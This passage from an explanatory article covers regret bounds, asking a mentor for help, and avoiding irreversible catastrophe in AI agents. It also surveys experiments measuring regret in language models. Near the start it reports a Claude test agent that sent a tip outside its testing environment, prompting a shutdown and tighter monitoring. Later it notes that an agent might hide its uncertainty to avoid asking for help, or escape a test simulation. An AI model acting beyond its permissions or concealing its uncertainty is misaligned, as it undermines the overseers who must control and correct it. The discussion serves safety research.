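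The safety case based on debate avoids much of this delay by evaluating every action. It also lowers ρ by keeping the agent offline, where it can't submit forms to anyone. Anthropic instead shut down the testing process responsible when it discovered the tip, and later turned off internet access for all internal tests of Claude until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Stopping an agent limits the harm to ρ times the number of decisions made before somebody notices. This limit holds even if the losses aren't convex and training can't find an aligned model. However, at $10 per decision, 7,200 decisions could still cost $72,000, and the agent does no work once it has been stopped.

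## When one mistake cannot be undone

Retraining or stopping an agent limits the harm only if no single decision does much damage, but some decisions do. If the office agent sends a client's confidential contract to a competitor, handling the next 9,999 tasks well won't make up for it.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the *Heaven or Hell* problem. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state with high reward forever, and the other to a state with low reward forever. Nothing the agent can observe beforehand shows which is which.

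Suppose the reward per round is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell. An agent that tosses a coin ends up in Hell half the time, so its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000. An agent that favours one action does better if that action leads to Heaven and worse if it leads to Hell, so its expected regret in the worse case is above 5,000. Later data can't help, because the agent learns where an action leads only by taking it, and it can't then undo the choice.

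### Why low regret permits catastrophe

Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, for example because its environment sometimes resets or because it can reach any state from any other. Other results assume that the agent has a policy known to be safe.

Some definitions of regret, such as external regret, also fail to capture the problem. If the comparator takes over from whatever state the agent has reached, an agent in Hell has no regret. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state like Hell a *trap*, and points out that learners built for low regret of this kind in general environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

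A sublinear regret bound is too weak to make catastrophe unlikely, even if it counts every error in full. Over 10,000 tasks, Hedge's bound allows up to 186 more mistakes than the best rule makes. If the agent makes all 186 and each has a 1% chance of being catastrophic, the probability that none is catastrophic is only 15%. Over a million tasks, the bound allows 1,858 extra mistakes and that probability falls to about one in 100 million, even though the average regret per task falls by a factor of ten.

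### The product of the payoffs

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore replace the sum of losses with a product. In round t the agent sees an input xₜ and takes an action yₜ. Its payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided none has happened before. The probability of getting through the whole run is then

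∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

If every action is 99.99% safe, this is only 37% for 10,000 tasks. For 99%, every action has to be 99.9999% safe.

The agent has a mentor with a fixed policy πᵐ, which gives one action for every input. In any round the agent can ask the mentor, who shows what they would do, and the agent then receives the payoff of that action. It never sees the payoffs themselves, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Its regret is

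log ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − log ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

The logarithms make the measure stricter. Suppose the mentor has a 1% chance of getting through a very dangerous run and the agent has a 0.01% chance. The plain difference is less than one percentage point, but the difference in natural logarithms is 4.6. The formula works only if the mentor's payoffs stay above some positive minimum.

The aim is *subconstant* regret, meaning total regret, not just average regret, goes to zero as the horizon grows. The number of queries must grow sublinearly, so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

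The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which requires that for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side compares the action the mentor would take in situation x with the action the mentor would take in x′, when both are taken in x. If the two situations are similar, the second action must be almost as safe as the first. For example, if a doctor safely ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring an otherwise similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too.

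### Too few questions

These assumptions are not yet enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that makes a sublinear number of queries has unbounded regret in the worst case, even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoffs never change.

The proof divides the scale from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the edges, but its payoff dips in the middle as far as local generalisation allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the action that is safe throughout can differ from one section to the next, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other.

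Suppose there are a million tasks, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, and about 900,000 tasks fall into them. The agent has to guess on these tasks and gets about 450,000 wrong. A wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together these risks leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the mentor would certainly have avoided.

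With a million sections, each dip would be so shallow that an agent that was wrong every time would still get through with probability at least 61%. The construction therefore uses more sections than queries but fewer sections than tasks, which is always possible if the number of queries is sublinear.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

The mentor in this proof may follow any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies. The problem becomes solvable under the conditions that make ordinary online learning possible. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that has either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the adversary is smoothed. The algorithm in the 2026 paper has three steps:

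1. An ordinary online learner guesses what the mentor would do. It learns from queries that the agent makes at random, with probability k/T in each round.
2. The agent checks its record of unfamiliar inputs on which it asked for help and the mentor took the guessed action. If none of them is within a distance ε of the current input, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the record.
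3. Otherwise, it takes the guessed action.

The guess in step 3 may be wrong, but the mentor has taken the same action on an input at most ε away, so by local generalisation a wrong guess adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe. If the learner makes R wrong guesses, the total added risk is at most LεR.

For example, suppose that each of the office agent's inputs is a number between 0 and 1, L is 1, there are two actions, and the mentor follows one of the 1,000 rules. A learner that draws at random from the surviving rules makes at most 6.9 expected mistakes with full feedback, and at most T/k times as many with random queries. Plaut and colleagues set k to T^(3/4) and ε to 1/√T for inputs like these, which gives the following limits:

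| Tasks | Queries | Wrong guesses | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,270 (13%) | 69 | 69% |
| 1 million | 33,800 (3.4%) | 218 | 22% |
| 100 million | 1.02 million (1.0%) | 691 | 6.9% |

From the first row to the last, the number of wrong guesses rises by a factor of 10 but ε falls by a factor of 100, so the total added risk falls by a factor of 10. The guarantee is still nearly useless at 10,000 tasks.

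For inputs made up of n numbers, the regret is at most of order

L T^(−1/(2n+2)) (d log T + 1/σ),

where d is the dimension of the policy class and σ measures how smoothed the adversary is. With a finite Littlestone dimension, the term 1/σ disappears. The version with logarithms also has to be divided by the lowest possible payoff. The number of queries is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), times a factor that depends on d, σ and how widely the inputs are spread.

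The total risk can fall as the horizon grows only because the agent chooses k and ε to suit the horizon. An agent with more tasks ahead of it is more careful from the first one. Plaut and colleagues suggest the doubling trick for agents that don't know the horizon, but this weakens the guarantee, because risks taken in early blocks stay in the total and keep it from going to zero. In the example, if the first block has 100 million tasks and each later block is twice as long as the one before, the limits on risk for all the blocks add up to about 43%.

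### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2025 model counts only catastrophes, not how well the agent does its work. It also scores the mentor on the inputs the agent encounters, although the mentor's actions might have led to different ones. The 2026 paper removes both restrictions. Its setting is a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent may be unable to return to a state it has left, and nobody resets it.

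Regret is now the total reward the mentor would be expected to earn by acting from the start, minus the agent's expected total reward. As with policy regret, the mentor's reward is calculated over the whole history that the mentor's own actions would have produced. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

The proof consists of three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

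1. **From full feedback to queries.** Any learner that normally sees the right answer in every round can learn from random queries instead. If its regret over k rounds is R(k), its regret over T rounds is at most (T/k)R(k). Since the mentor's policy is in the class, R(k) can be of order d log k + 1/σ. The usual √k would be too large for the last step.
2. **From queries to avoiding catastrophe.** The agent adds the familiarity check, which gives it a subconstant catastrophe regret C.
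3. **From avoiding catastrophe to reward.** The same algorithm, unchanged, has a reward regret of at most (T + 1)C.

For the third reduction, Plaut and colleagues show that, in the states the agent visits, its actions earn at most C less in total than the mentor's would. The rest of the regret arises because the agent visits worse states than the mentor would have. Each departure from the mentor's action slightly changes the probabilities of all later states. These changes add up to at most C, but they can reduce the reward in each of the T rounds, so this part is at most TC. If C stayed constant instead of going to zero, the regret could grow in proportion to T.

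This step also needs local generalisation for the state transitions. An action that the mentor takes in a similar state must lead to nearly the same next-state probabilities as the mentor's action in the current state.

The final bounds on reward regret and on queries are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first no-regret guarantee for infinitely many states without resets or recoverable errors. But the exponent is close to 1 unless n is very small. Leaving out constants and the factor d log T + 1/σ, the bound gives these figures:

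| Numbers per input (n) | Average regret over a million steps | Steps until the average is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 0.32 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10⁴⁴ |

The average regret can never exceed 1, so a bound is informative only if it is below 1. With d = 1 and a million steps, the logarithm alone multiplies these figures by about 14, and only the bound for n = 1 stays below 1, at 0.44.

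### Starting with a list of possible worlds

This agent has only a class of policies the mentor might follow and a way to measure similarity, with no model of its surroundings. In earlier proposals, the agent starts with more knowledge about what might be dangerous.

In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how an advisor behaves. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state it has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a short interval. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates the decision to the advisor.

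This solves Heaven or Hell with one delegation. A different action is safe under each of the two hypotheses, and the advisor takes the safe one. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates, and the advisor's choice reveals which hypothesis is true.

Kosoy's agent can also do much better than its advisor. If every action is safe, an advisor that acts at random meets the conditions, and the agent still learns to act almost optimally. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only performance close to the mentor's.

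Kosoy's regret bound uses a discount factor γ, by which each reward counts slightly less than the one before, so the effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ). Average regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), or 0.03 for a horizon of a million rounds, with about 32 delegations. But for N hypotheses, the worst-case bound on regret also contains a factor of N^(3/2). With 1,000 hypotheses, this factor is about 32,000, and the bound becomes informative only for horizons above 10¹⁸. (Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as linear in the number of states, but Kosoy's theorem states it in terms of N and leaves a bound in terms of states for later work.)

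*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many hypotheses and lets the next event depend on the entire past. The agent takes just enough of its most probable world-models to cover a share β of its total belief, and follows the policy with the best worst case among them. It also draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and defers to the mentor when the modelled mentor would do sufficiently better in that world than the agent would in its own worst case.

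The agent can avoid a catastrophe that nobody has described to it, such as deleting the customer database. One of its models matches the true world exactly until the first deletion, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can refute this model before the database is gone. As long as the agent considers this model, the worst-case reward for deletion is zero, so the agent does something else. If the worst-case reward is zero for every option, it asks the mentor.

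The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the model that predicts disaster. If w is one in a million, a β of 0.99999999 keeps this probability at or below 1%. The theorem also covers harmless new events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave those to the mentor too, such as sending the company's first invoice in a new currency.

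Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's and that the probability of a query goes to zero, but they give no rate for either. Their performance result compares the two policies from wherever the agent already is, so an agent in Hell could satisfy it. Only the theorem about unprecedented events protects against getting there. The agent is also generally impossible to compute in practice.

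The Alignment Forum post *Online Learning 2* describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's for dealing with catastrophes by letting them happen where they do no harm. The learner first tries options in a simulation, or on cases that people only evaluate, and then must commit to one that almost always avoids catastrophe. Testing on ordinary inputs would take far too long if only one in a billion is dangerous, so the learner also tests each option on inputs drawn from a guess at where that option is likely to fail. If the guess gives each dangerous input at least 1% of its true probability among the failures, the learner finds one in about 100 tries.

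The number of tests then depends on the quality of the guess, not on how rare catastrophes are. According to the post, a good enough guess for every option may be very hard to find, and the method fails if the AI system can escape from the simulation. In an extension, an adversary chooses the inputs and the learner chooses when to test. Regret and the number of tests are then both of order T^(5/6), which is 100,000 for a million rounds.

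| Approach | What the agent starts with | States or inputs | Mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Online Learning 2* | A rough guess at the dangerous inputs | Random inputs from a known distribution | None, but a harmless test phase |
| Kosoy | A finite list that includes the truth | Finitely many states | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally |
| Cohen and Hutter | A countable list that includes the truth | Any history | Any policy on a countable list |
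| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor's policy class and a measure of similarity | Infinitely many states | A fixed policy in the class |

### Mentors who make mistakes

An agent with no regret is still only as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on each task, the agent and the mentor each have a 63% chance of causing at least one within 10,000 tasks. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, the application should perhaps not go ahead.

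The earlier approaches tolerate dangerous mistakes no better. Kosoy's agent can learn from an incompetent advisor but not from an unsafe one. In Cohen and Hutter's approach, once the mentor has made a mistake even a single time, such as deleting the database, the theorem no longer limits the probability that the agent will repeat it.

The learner in the first reduction needs the realizable setting, so the guarantee also fails if the mentor sometimes answers the same question differently, even if both answers are safe.

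Asking a mentor for a demonstration has an advantage over asking for approval. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may not recognise that a complicated plan leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never come up with it.

### Situations that only look familiar

Local generalisation can fail if the similarity measure leaves out something important. If the office agent's inputs record only recipient and size, the distance between a harmless file and one containing another client's data can be zero, in which case no value of L makes the assumption true.

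Plaut and colleagues answer a similar objection about X-rays. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not similar, and a better description would show this. They add that the agent doesn't need to know this description or the constant L, only to recognise when the current situation is far from every relevant earlier one. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy on paper, but the guarantee then depends on how well the agent detects unfamiliar situations. They acknowledge that the theorem requires the equivalent of a perfect detector, and that building one is a major open problem.

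Experiments suggest that existing detectors are far from perfect. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, reports tests on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall.

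The researchers then let the agent hand control to a mentor and compared ways of deciding when. Two sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Simpler methods did best, such as asking when the agent gave no action a high probability, or asking with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed-probability method makes a request more likely the longer a level takes, which works in CoinRun because running to the wrong place does no harm. An agent with a destructive goal might already have done the damage by the time it asked.

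Plaut argues that better training alone can't solve the problem. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and then finds a vase there. Nothing in its training data indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so it has to find out from someone.

### The number of dimensions

Describing an email realistically takes far more than ten numbers. With 100 numbers, the bound on average regret over a million steps is 0.93, ignoring constants, and the bound on queries would allow the agent to ask about nearly every task.

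The exponent in the bound is high because the number of examples needed to cover an n-dimensional space grows exponentially with n, not because some errors are irreversible. A 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko for infinitely many states has the same exponent even though all errors are recoverable, as Plaut and colleagues point out. They expect that a set of mentor decisions collected in advance could improve the bounds significantly, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with its own queries. They have not yet proved such a bound, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

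### If nobody answers

The theorems also assume that the mentor responds before the agent has to act. Plaut accepts that people may be too slow, or too few for the number of agents. Under the agenda, developers therefore shouldn't deploy high-stakes agents that they can't at least partly supervise. While an agent waits for help, it should do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy.

A misaligned agent might also hide its uncertainty to avoid asking. Plaut agrees that this is likely, and intends the approach for training, not for catching such an agent after release. Training would aim to make the agent uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask. The regret bounds apply only to an agent that runs the algorithm, so they don't show whether training can make an agent uncertain in this way.

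One project in the agenda tested a simpler form of caution on agents built from language models. The researchers added an instruction to quit whenever the agent couldn't rule out negative consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety ratings rose by 0.4 and average helpfulness ratings fell by 0.03. A better average rating doesn't guarantee a limit on the probability of a single irreversible error. But the instruction requires neither a mentor nor a measure of distance, and developers can add it to existing agents.

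## Measuring regret in a running system

Most AI systems have no proven regret bound. Their developers can still measure regret on a particular sequence of tasks, but unlike a bound, which covers every sequence, the result applies only to that one.

### The procedure

1. For every task, the developers log the input, the agent's decision and its loss. If the agent chooses at random, they also log the probability of each option.
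2. Before the run, they fix the comparators, such as the office agent's 1,000 rules.
3. After each task t, they add up every rule's losses so far and subtract the lowest total from the agent's total. This is the regret at t.
4. They plot regret against t with logarithmic scales on both axes. If regret equals c × t^β, its logarithm is log c + β log t, which is a straight line with slope β.
5. They repeat the test on adversarial sequences, where the losses react to the agent's probabilities, and on sequences where the best rule changes.

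If regret is 50 after 1,000 tasks and 158 after 10,000, the slope on a log-log plot is log₁₀(158/50) ≈ 0.5, which matches √T growth. If regret is instead 500 after 10,000 tasks, the slope is 1 and regret is growing linearly.

Step 2 matters because anyone who picks the comparators afterwards can produce almost any regret figure. A rule copied from the log of the user's reactions makes no mistakes, while a list of bad rules makes the agent's regret negative.

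Sometimes nobody can calculate the best total in hindsight. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) avoids this problem by taking each agent's regret and subtracting the regret of an agent that chooses at random. The unknown total appears in both regrets and cancels out. The difference can rank agents, but it can't show whether any of them has sublinear regret.

The comparator may also depend on the agent under test. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) compares pricing agents with an oracle that knows what each customer would pay. The oracle's profit depends on the rival offers in that run, so the paper also recalculates that profit using the median rival offer across all the models.

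### What a finite run cannot show

Park, Liu and colleagues knew of no principled test for sublinear regret on a finite run, so *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) proposes two. One uses the slope in step 4. The other counts how often average regret falls from one round to the next, and calculates the probability of that many falls if rises and falls were equally likely.

Average regret and the slope of regret on a log-log plot can both mislead. Suppose an agent makes 20 extra mistakes while it learns, plus one extra mistake in every 100 tasks forever. Its regret after t tasks is 20 + 0.01t, which is linear, but its average regret falls on every task. The slope is only 0.2 around task 500, below the 0.5 expected for √t regret, but it rises to 0.83 by task 10,000 and continues towards 1. A learner with sublinear regret can also look linear if it explores at first, because its slope can be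 near 1 until it starts to use what it has found.

A longer run helps with this, but it doesn't show how an algorithm performs on sequences that nobody thought to try. Adam's linear regret, for example, was found only on a sequence constructed to cause it. Models may also have learned the test problems in training. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) asked models to find the lowest point of standard mathematical functions. Models could give the exact textbook answer for two of them, with a regret of zero, so the paper also tested disguised versions.

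### Missing outcomes

Step 3 requires the loss of every comparator, but a log usually contains only the outcome of the action the agent took. Replacing the missing losses with averages from the log can give the regret estimate the wrong sign.

Suppose the agent emails 9,000 easy-going clients, of whom 5% complain, and phones 1,000 difficult ones, of whom 20% complain. It receives 450 + 200 = 650 complaints. Judging by the 5% complaint rate for emails in the log, emailing all 10,000 clients would appear to cause 500 complaints, so the agent's regret against that rule appears to be 150. But if half of the difficult clients would have complained about an email, always emailing would have caused 450 + 500 = 950 complaints, and the true regret is −300.

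*Causal LLM Routing* (2025) addresses the same problem in systems that choose which language model answers each question. It estimates the missing outcomes with causal inference methods that correct for how the logged choices were made. These corrections work only if the log includes whatever influenced those choices.

A safer method is to randomise a few decisions and use importance weighting, as EXP3 does. If the agent emails a random 2% of the difficult clients, about 10 of them complain, and each complaint counts 50 times. The estimate is correct on average but typically off by about 160 complaints. Weighting cannot estimate the number of complaints if the agent never emails a difficult client.

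### GPT-4 as a decision maker

In the 2024 experiments by Park and colleagues, GPT-4 assigned probabilities to two actions in each round and then received both losses, which ranged from 0 to 10. The prompt contained the history but no instruction to minimise regret. When losses were random or followed a trend, GPT-4's regret was sublinear in most cases by both tests, and sometimes lower than that of follow the regularised leader. GPT-4 also did well on an alternating sequence on which follow the leader performs badly, because it recognised the pattern.

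In runs of 500 rounds, the newer GPT-4o saw only each action's total past loss. Its slopes on two kinds of random losses were 0.85 and 0.86, compared with 0.60 and 0.64 for follow-the-regularised-leader. All four slopes are below 1, but if those of 0.85 and 0.60 continued up to 10,000 rounds, GPT-4o's average regret would fall by about a third and follow-the-regularised-leader's by 70%.

In 20 runs of each of two harder loss sequences, Park and colleagues could not reject linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. One sequence added noise to the alternating losses. The other assigned a loss of 10 to whichever action GPT-4 gave the higher probability, and 0 to the other action. An agent that gives one action a probability of 80% then has an expected loss of 8 per round, while the better fixed action loses at most 5 per round on average.

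In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested language models under bandit feedback, with five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In 5 out of 10 runs of 100 rounds with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button after round 50. Its median reward was still higher than that of two standard bandit algorithms, which almost never failed in this way. Some of GPT-4's runs found the best button early and stayed with it, which hid the failures. Over 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs failed in this way, and GPT-4's reward was well below that of the algorithms.

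A short run can therefore rank agents in the wrong order. Longer runs cost more because every round is a separate query to the model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead counted two warning signs: runs that abandon the best option and runs that keep choosing all options about equally often. The only combination of model and prompt they tested that avoided both was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a table of average rewards and an instruction to reason step by step.

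In one of Park and colleagues' tests, however, the losses followed a regular pattern, and GPT-4 had far higher regret with summarised losses than with the full history. A table of averages suits random rewards, but it omits the order in which losses occurred.

### Training models to lower regret

A model can understand a task and still explore poorly. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Google's Gemma2 27B gave correct explanations for its choices 87% of the time. In 58% of the cases where its explanation was correct, it still chose the best-looking option among those it had already tried. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning lowered the cumulative regret of the smaller 2B and 9B versions.

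Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, used regret to select training data. The model attempts each problem several times, the trainer keeps the attempts with the lowest regret, and the model learns to imitate them before the process repeats. The trainer can calculate regret because it generated the rewards, but the model doesn't need this information after training. According to the paper, the method improved several language models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini.

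The most informative test used a very small network with a single attention layer. When the network received all rewards as feedback, training brought its weights close to a form that reproduces Hedge. Although it trained on 25 rounds, its regret remained competitive over 100 rounds and on new kinds of rewards. With bandit feedback, it learned to explore first and then narrow its choices.

The slopes printed on the plots are weaker evidence than the resemblance to Hedge, because Hedge has a proven bound. Follow the leader has a printed slope of 6.665 on the adaptive sequence, but linear regret has a slope of 1 on logarithmic axes. If that sequence again assigns a loss of 10 to the preferred action, follow the leader loses 10 per round and the best of three fixed actions loses 3.33, a difference of about 6.67. The printed slope therefore seems to be regret per round, so a value below 1 doesn't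 indicate sublinear growth.

Other studies examine what such training should target. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) trains a similar small network directly on swap regret. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates losses due to wrong probabilities from losses due to poor use of them. Training only on decisions lowered total regret in all three of the paper's tasks, but the benefit was much smaller when the model had to state its probabilities before acting. This suggests the model had learned better actions without learning better forecasts.

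### Newer models

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested three models on repeated choices between two planets. One planet paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds reversed or became equal. Each model played 200 runs of 250 choices. The table shows the results when the changes followed no fixed order. Regret covers up to 20 choices after a change, and each wrong choice adds 60.

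| | Regret after a change | Choices before leaving the old option | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 369 | 10.9 | 131 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 317 | 10.1 | 136 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 460 | 27.4 | 118 |
| Humans | 354 | 2.9 | 137 |

Gemini had lower regret than the humans, although it stayed with the old option more than three times as long. This is partly because, about a quarter of the time, the odds became equal for a while and then returned to their earlier values, so an agent that ignored the change was right. In a fixed cycle, where the better planet always switched, DeepSeek's regret was 812. The odds also changed sooner for agents that chose well, so the agents didn't all face the same sequence.

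*Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* also found that language models adapted less well than people in changing settings, even though the two had similar regret in some of those settings. Developers of systems that must respond quickly to change should therefore measure regret just after each change as well as over the whole run.

*Semantic Bandits* (2026) finds that the names of the options bias exploration, so regret measured with neutral labels may not predict regret with suggestive ones.

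*CrashGym* (2026) measured regret per decision in simulated market crashes. GPT-5.5's average regret was 10.0 when it could only observe the market and 1.6 when it could first run experiments of its choice. It found the best action in 31 of 48 cases with observation alone and in 45 with experiments. Three other deployments also had lower average regret with experiments, although for one the uncertainty range included no improvement. Letting the models choose their experiments had no clear advantage over a fixed mix. These figures compare separate decisions, so they don't show how regret grows with T.

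Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested language models separately on exploring and on exploiting what is already known. They found reasoning models the most promising at exploiting, but still too slow or expensive for many applications.

### Do networks keep learning?

In all these tests, the model's weights stay fixed while it plays, and it learns only from the history in its prompt. Christiano's low-stakes argument instead relies on continuing to train the weights, and on his conjecture that networks trained by gradient descent behave as if they had an online regret bound.

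In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues tested whether a network can keep learning as its tasks change. They trained one network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of pictures apart. With one step size, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a linear model. The tasks had not become harder, so the drop came from the network losing its ability to learn, which the researchers call *loss of plasticity*.

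A network that stays 12 percentage points less accurate than a fresh one makes 12 extra mistakes in every 100 predictions. Christiano's comparator is the best model that training can find, and training can find a better one by starting again, so the network's regret against that comparator grows linearly. A regret bound against one fixed set of weights could still hold, because those weights might also do badly on 2,000 different tasks.

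Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline with *continual backpropagation*, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. Later, Vivek Farias and Adam Jozefiak proposed resetting units that have stopped responding, and Alex Lewandowski and colleagues proposed a penalty that limits how strongly each layer stretches or shrinks its inputs. Developers can also restart from an earlier copy of the network.

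The conjecture is therefore too strong for plain gradient descent over long periods of change, but it may hold for training that includes such repairs. The picture experiments used small networks, so they don't show how soon a large language model would lose plasticity. Researchers could track this by measuring regret during training. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines such a measure, based on the data source with the highest loss at each step. It relates this measure to the regret of the optimiser and the regret of the method that chooses the data.

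### A bound next to a measurement

*Speculative decoding* speeds up a large language model by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. The more tokens the large model accepts, the faster the text is generated. Draft models often specialise, so the system has to choose one before it is clear which will do best on the current text.

Earlier methods treated the choice of draft model as a bandit problem. *Not-a-Bandit* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the system can get full information. Once the large model has approved a piece of text, the system can run every draft model on it and estimate how many tokens the large model would have accepted from each. This takes about 2.5 milliseconds per draft model, compared with 76 for one pass of the large model. The choice of draft model doesn't change the distribution of the final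 text, so the learner and the comparator operate under the same conditions.

Some feedback still arrives late. If the large model rejects the third token of a draft, the system can't yet measure how many tokens of another model's draft it would have accepted. Counting only the tokens seen so far could make the system keep using a worse draft model, so it waits for more text before it updates.

With N draft models and drafts of K tokens, the proof limits total regret over T tokens to

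2√(2(2K + 1)T ln N),

where a loss of 1 is a shortfall of K + 1 tokens. For seven draft models and K = 8, the average shortfall is at most 4.6 tokens per draft after 1,000 tokens and 1.5 after 10,000. The table gives averages over seven subjects with Llama-3.1-8B as the large model.

| Method | Tokens gained per check | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| No draft model | 1.00 | 18 |
| EXP3 | 4.86 | 65 |
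| Upper confidence bound | 5.09 | 69 |
| One general draft model | 5.69 | 74 |
| Full-information method | 7.15 | 90 |
| Best specialist for each subject | 7.43 | 98 |

The full-information method is only 0.28 tokens behind the best specialists. The bound guarantees a gap this small only after about 270,000 tokens, though the comparison is approximate because the bound averages over tokens and the table over checks. Measured regret also stopped growing early in the run instead of rising with √T. Liu and colleagues attribute this to their version of Hedge, which adapts quickly when one draft model is clearly best.

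The regret bound doesn't strictly cover the system that Liu and colleagues measured. It applies to a method that tolerates any sequence of losses, but their experiments used a faster way of handling delays, whose guarantee assumes that losses are drawn independently from a fixed source. Liu and colleagues use the faster method as a heuristic, because successive tokens depend on each other and so break that assumption.

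They also tested a shift in the inputs by adding an instruction to produce two answers and choose one. A classifier trained to pick the right specialist draft model was 100% accurate on familiar prompts, but with the added instruction it sent 98% of medical questions and 90% of maths questions to the wrong one. On the medical questions, with Qwen-3-8B as the large model, the system using the classifier produced 28 tokens per second, while the online learner produced 66.
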